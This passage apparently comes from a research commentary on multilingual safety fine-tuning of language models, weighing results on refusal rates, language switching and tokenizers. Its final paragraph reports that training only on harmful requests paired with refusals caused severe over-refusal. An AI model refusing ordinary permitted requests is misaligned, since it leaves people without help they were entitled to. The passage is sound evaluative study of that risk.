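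For the 8-billion-parameter model, English-only training did better in the lower-resource languages than training in all 12. This doesn't fit Krasnodębska and colleagues' general conclusion that English-only training is insufficient. But English-only training also reduced the share of this model's answers that were in the language of the question, by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. If the model switched to English, it could use the English refusals it had just learned. The larger model nearly always answered in the right language, so its results are better evidence about refusal in those languages.

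The tokenizer stayed the same throughout these experiments. In the lower-resource languages, the larger model's unsafe-response rate still fell from 68.7% to 0.8%, so the way its tokenizer splits those languages doesn't prevent reliable refusal. But Krasnodębska and colleagues didn't measure fertility, and their languages don't include Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian or Kazakh. Their models had already learned to refuse once, so relearning may have been easier than learning from scratch.

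The training examples were all harmful requests paired with refusals. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, training on harmful prompts alone caused severe over-refusal. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested general knowledge, which hardly changed, and the fluency and correctness of answers to harmless prompts. They didn't test harmless requests that sound harmful, where over-refusal is most likely to appear.
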